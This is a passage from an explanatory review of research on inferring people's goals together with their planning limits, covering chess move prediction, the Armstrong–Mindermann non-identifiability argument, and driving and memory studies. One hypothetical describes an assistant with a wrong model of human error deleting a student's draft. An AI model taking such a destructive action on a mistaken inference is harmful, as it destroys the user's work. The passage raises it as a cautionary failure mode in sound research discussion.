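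To measure what this information contributes, Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller, nearly identical models, only one of which had access to it. That model was 0.73 points more accurate overall, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.77 from a paired test on nearly 1.5 million positions. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the gain was 2.45 points. People blundered on 11.6% of these positions and the model on 11.4%. When the researchers gave the model the same positions with a comfortable amount of time left, it blundered on 9.0%.

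*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a similar benefit in rapid games, where players have more time. Adding clock information to a model that already used the previous 20 moves raised its accuracy by 2.38 percentage points, to 55.23%. Both results support L-IBM's assumption that time pressure changes people's moves in predictable ways. Neither model searches, so the results also show that a model can learn these changes without simulating a shorter search.

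Search does seem to help predict the moves of the very strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish's scores for Maia-3's 16 most likely moves to adjust its predictions. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. To check that the scores were responsible, Carlson trained matched models with and without them on the same data. With the scores, the log probability of the players' actual moves improved by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000.

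Carlson found gains of less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but this is weak evidence about whether those players search, because the blitz positions in that range had no Stockfish scores. Neither did any positions below 2500. A parallel experiment in Go gives a better comparison, because Carlson supplied search results for both amateurs and professionals. The search results made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%.

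## What inferred budgets offer to reward learning

An observer who knows how far a person searched before acting need not conclude that the person didn't want a goal they missed. People learn to reason like this early in life. Jacob and colleagues cite 1995 research by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff in which children as young as 18 months could tell from a failed attempt what someone was trying to do.

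Only the maze experiment tested this promise, because it was the only one that required inferring rewards and budgets together. MIT News describes the task as inferring "someone's navigation goals from prior routes", but the routes came from simulated agents. In the colour game and in chess, the researchers assumed that people wanted to win. For chess, they also fixed the network that estimates the value of each position before fitting the budgets, so the fitting could not change the goals that the model assigned to players. The paper's human data therefore show how well budgets predict behaviour, but not whether they help an observer learn what people want.

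### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose a walker always leaves a building by an exit two corridors away, although there is another exit eight corridors away. The walker may know both exits and prefer the near one, or may prefer the far one but never find it because they search only four corridors ahead. If both explanations give the near exit a 95% probability on every trip, with 5% left for slips, they predict the walker's behaviour equally well. An observer who initially considered the two explanations equally likely will therefore still do so after a hundred trips.

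A better test than starting the walker closer to the far exit is to make that exit easier to find without changing the distance, for example by putting up a sign at the start. A walker who started closer and switched to the far exit could have just found it, or could have known about it all along and disliked the distance. With the sign up, a walker who had not found the far exit now goes there 95% of the time, while one who prefers the near exit or finds the far one too distant goes there only 5% of the time. One trip to the far exit therefore moves the odds to 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, in favour of the short search.

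The test works because the observer has already ruled out other explanations, such as the possibility that the walker likes the near exit best but follows signs out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can never rule out all such alternatives. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

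Such a planner seems contrived, so it is natural to look for the simplest explanation instead. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of the walker are absurd:

- The walker wants nothing and takes the near exit by a fixed rule.
- At every step, the walker wants to do exactly what it does.
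- At every step, the walker wants to avoid what it does, and always picks the option it likes least.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the walker's behaviour, which any complete explanation has to reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's wishes and failings would be longer. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in that account would add almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite either. This part of their argument is less formal than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

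Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or planning, which observation cannot supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

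### The assumptions that narrow the choice

L-IBM gets an answer by making assumptions of this kind. It specifies the search procedure, assumes that all the agents share a goal, and assumes that they usually choose what looks best to them, which rules out the walker who always picks the least-liked option. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) recommend separating what the researcher imposes on a model of behaviour from what the model learns from data. In L-IBM, the researcher imposes the search procedure and the shared goal, and the model learns the rewards and budgets.

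The shared goal can be very informative. Consider two walkers who want the same exit but may differ in how far they search. If neither makes random slips, each walker's choice depends on the preferred exit and the length of the search:

| Preferred exit | Choice after a short search | Choice after a long search |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Near |
| Far | Near | Far |

If one walker takes the far exit and another takes the near one, an observer who assumes they have the same goal can conclude that both prefer the far exit and that the second walker didn't search far enough. But if the walkers have different tastes, this conclusion is wrong, and an assistant that relied on it would keep sending the second walker to an exit they don't want. The assumption is safest in games like chess, where the rules give everyone the same aim, but there the observer has no goal left to infer. For people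 whose goals may differ, the observer would need something like the sign test for each person.

The assumption about planning can also be wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

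Shah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wrong model of human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the problem mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

One possible remedy is to learn the planning procedure from data as well. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents on small maps. Some of the agents were short-sighted, while others misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers used a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and predicts the agent's moves. In one version of the experiment, they did the following:

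1. They trained the network on tasks where they knew the agent's rewards, so that it learned how the agent plans.
2. They kept the network fixed and gave it the agent's behaviour in new tasks.
3. They adjusted the rewards in the new tasks until the network's predictions matched that behaviour.

In another version, Shah and colleagues knew none of the rewards and assumed instead that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about the agent did better overall. Shah and colleagues recommended something between learning everything and assuming everything. L-IBM fits this description, since it uses an exact search procedure and learns only how long the search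 runs. The comparison dates from 2019, however, and better networks could change the result.

If the observer has the right model of a person's errors, those errors can even help the observer infer what the person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from the move which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

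### Evidence from routes and traffic

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues, provides evidence from real drivers. According to Kim and colleagues, it found that a planning horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. This is compatible with limited foresight, but it is weak evidence that drivers think only ten steps ahead. Barnes and colleagues introduced the horizon to balance a planner that needs little computation against a more robust one that needs more, and the result may only mean that the extra computation was unnecessary.

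Kim and colleagues built a model in which foresight can vary with the situation. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. For each task, they trained several planners that shared one reward function but added up its rewards over different numbers of steps. The pedestrian planners used 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and the highway planners used 12 to 24, or about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds of driving. Each planner also had a learned estimate of the value of what came after its last step. Another network learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

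The researchers tested the models on episodes they had kept out of training. These are the shares of actions that each model predicted correctly:

| Model | Road crossing (%) | Highway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
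| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Letting the mixture vary within an episode added 3.0 points for pedestrians and 4.3 for drivers. When Jacob and colleagues fitted L-IBM to chess, they used the same distribution over budgets in every position, which is a weakness. The gain from moving from standard inverse reinforcement learning to one fixed depth is harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues changed other parts of the method at the same time.

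The new method predicted people's behavior better than the standard method, but the two learned similar rewards. Their rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from repeated training runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so switching methods changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining did. The agreement between the methods doesn't show that either identified what people wanted, since both could have made the same mistake.

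Both methods also separated what people wanted from what they did. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the reward functions learned by both methods favoured walking forward over standing still, although participants stood still more often in six. A method therefore doesn't always need to model limited foresight to infer that someone waiting at the kerb wants to cross.

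Plain imitation predicted people's actions better than any method that inferred rewards, as expected when the test episodes come from the same tasks as the training data. Inferring preferences is more useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The taxes had changed so little that past behaviour alone could not show how people would respond to a cut, so economists estimated people's preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. Researchers could test inferred budgets in a similar way by fitting them in one set of mazes or roads and then changing how hard the good options are to find.

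### How reliable are the inferred limits?

One of Kim and colleagues' depth measures compares a driver's inferred foresight near the car ahead with their foresight on an open road. They report that it varied a lot between training runs, with a reproducibility of only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After averaging over three runs and adjusting for task scores, they found a correlation of 0.42 with drivers' self-reported impulsivity. The corresponding correlation in the crossing task was −0.25 and could easily have arisen by chance. People who reported more anxiety showed less variation in inferred depth, but this relationship became statistically uncertain after the adjustment for task scores. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

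Even a perfect method can fail if the task reveals too little, as with the two-level tree that Dubey and colleagues used. Deeper trees revealed more about the planning horizon, but trees with three or four levels gave the most information per click, which matters if participants have limited patience.

Dubey and colleagues also report that the two-level tree perfectly identified one of the six types of agent, the one with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory. They take this as evidence that small tasks can reveal simple strategies. But the observer was right only one time in six overall, so it must have been wrong about the other five types. An observer that gave the same answer every time would better explain these results. High accuracy for one kind of person is therefore not enough to show that a task can measure how far people plan.

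### Errors that are not about search

The simulated agents in *More Than Irrational* show how forgetting can look like a preference. Each agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it and go to the matching exit. With perfect memory, an agent looks once and goes straight to the exit. An agent with a 70% chance of forgetting the object at each step sometimes turns back to look again, and an observer who assumes perfect memory might think it likes the room. In these simulations, an observer could instead estimate the rate of forgetting from behaviour, with an average error of 0.009 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the estimate relied on knowing the layout and how memories faded, and for a while the observer had trouble telling a rate of 0.4 from 0.6.

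Attention causes a different problem. In the driving task from *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice crossed two patches of it about equally often. Even with a bonus for ice, the best-fitting standard model mostly crossed only the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A larger search budget would not necessarily help, because a driver can plan the whole route in detail without considering the ice.

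### Using inferred limits to help people

MIT News describes an assistant that steps in before a person makes a mistake as a long-term aim, but Jacob and colleagues did not build or test one. Such an assistant would have to predict mistakes reliably enough to be worth listening to. In the chess experiment, L-IBM's top prediction was wrong for more than half of the moves, though an assistant could still limit itself to positions where most of the likely moves were bad.

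A later paper, *More Than Irrational*, presents an assistant that adapts to limits on a person's memory rather than on their search. The assistant was trained on simulated users of the object-matching task. At each step it could do nothing, incur a small penalty to remind the user of what they had seen, or incur a larger one to recommend a move. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to give moderately forgetful users more reminders and advice. It gave direct advice to users who forgot almost everything, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

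These users were all simulated, with memories that worked as the model assumed, and the assistant already knew which exit was correct. So the experiment supports matching help to a known kind of limit, but it doesn't test whether an assistant can learn someone's goal and limits together and then give useful help.

When an assistant is uncertain about a person's goal, a hint may be safer than taking over. In the walker example, the assistant could mention the far exit and let the walker choose. If the walker had missed that exit because of a short search, the hint would solve the problem. If the walker still took the near exit, the odds would move to 19 to 1 against the short-search explanation, and the assistant could stop mentioning the far exit.
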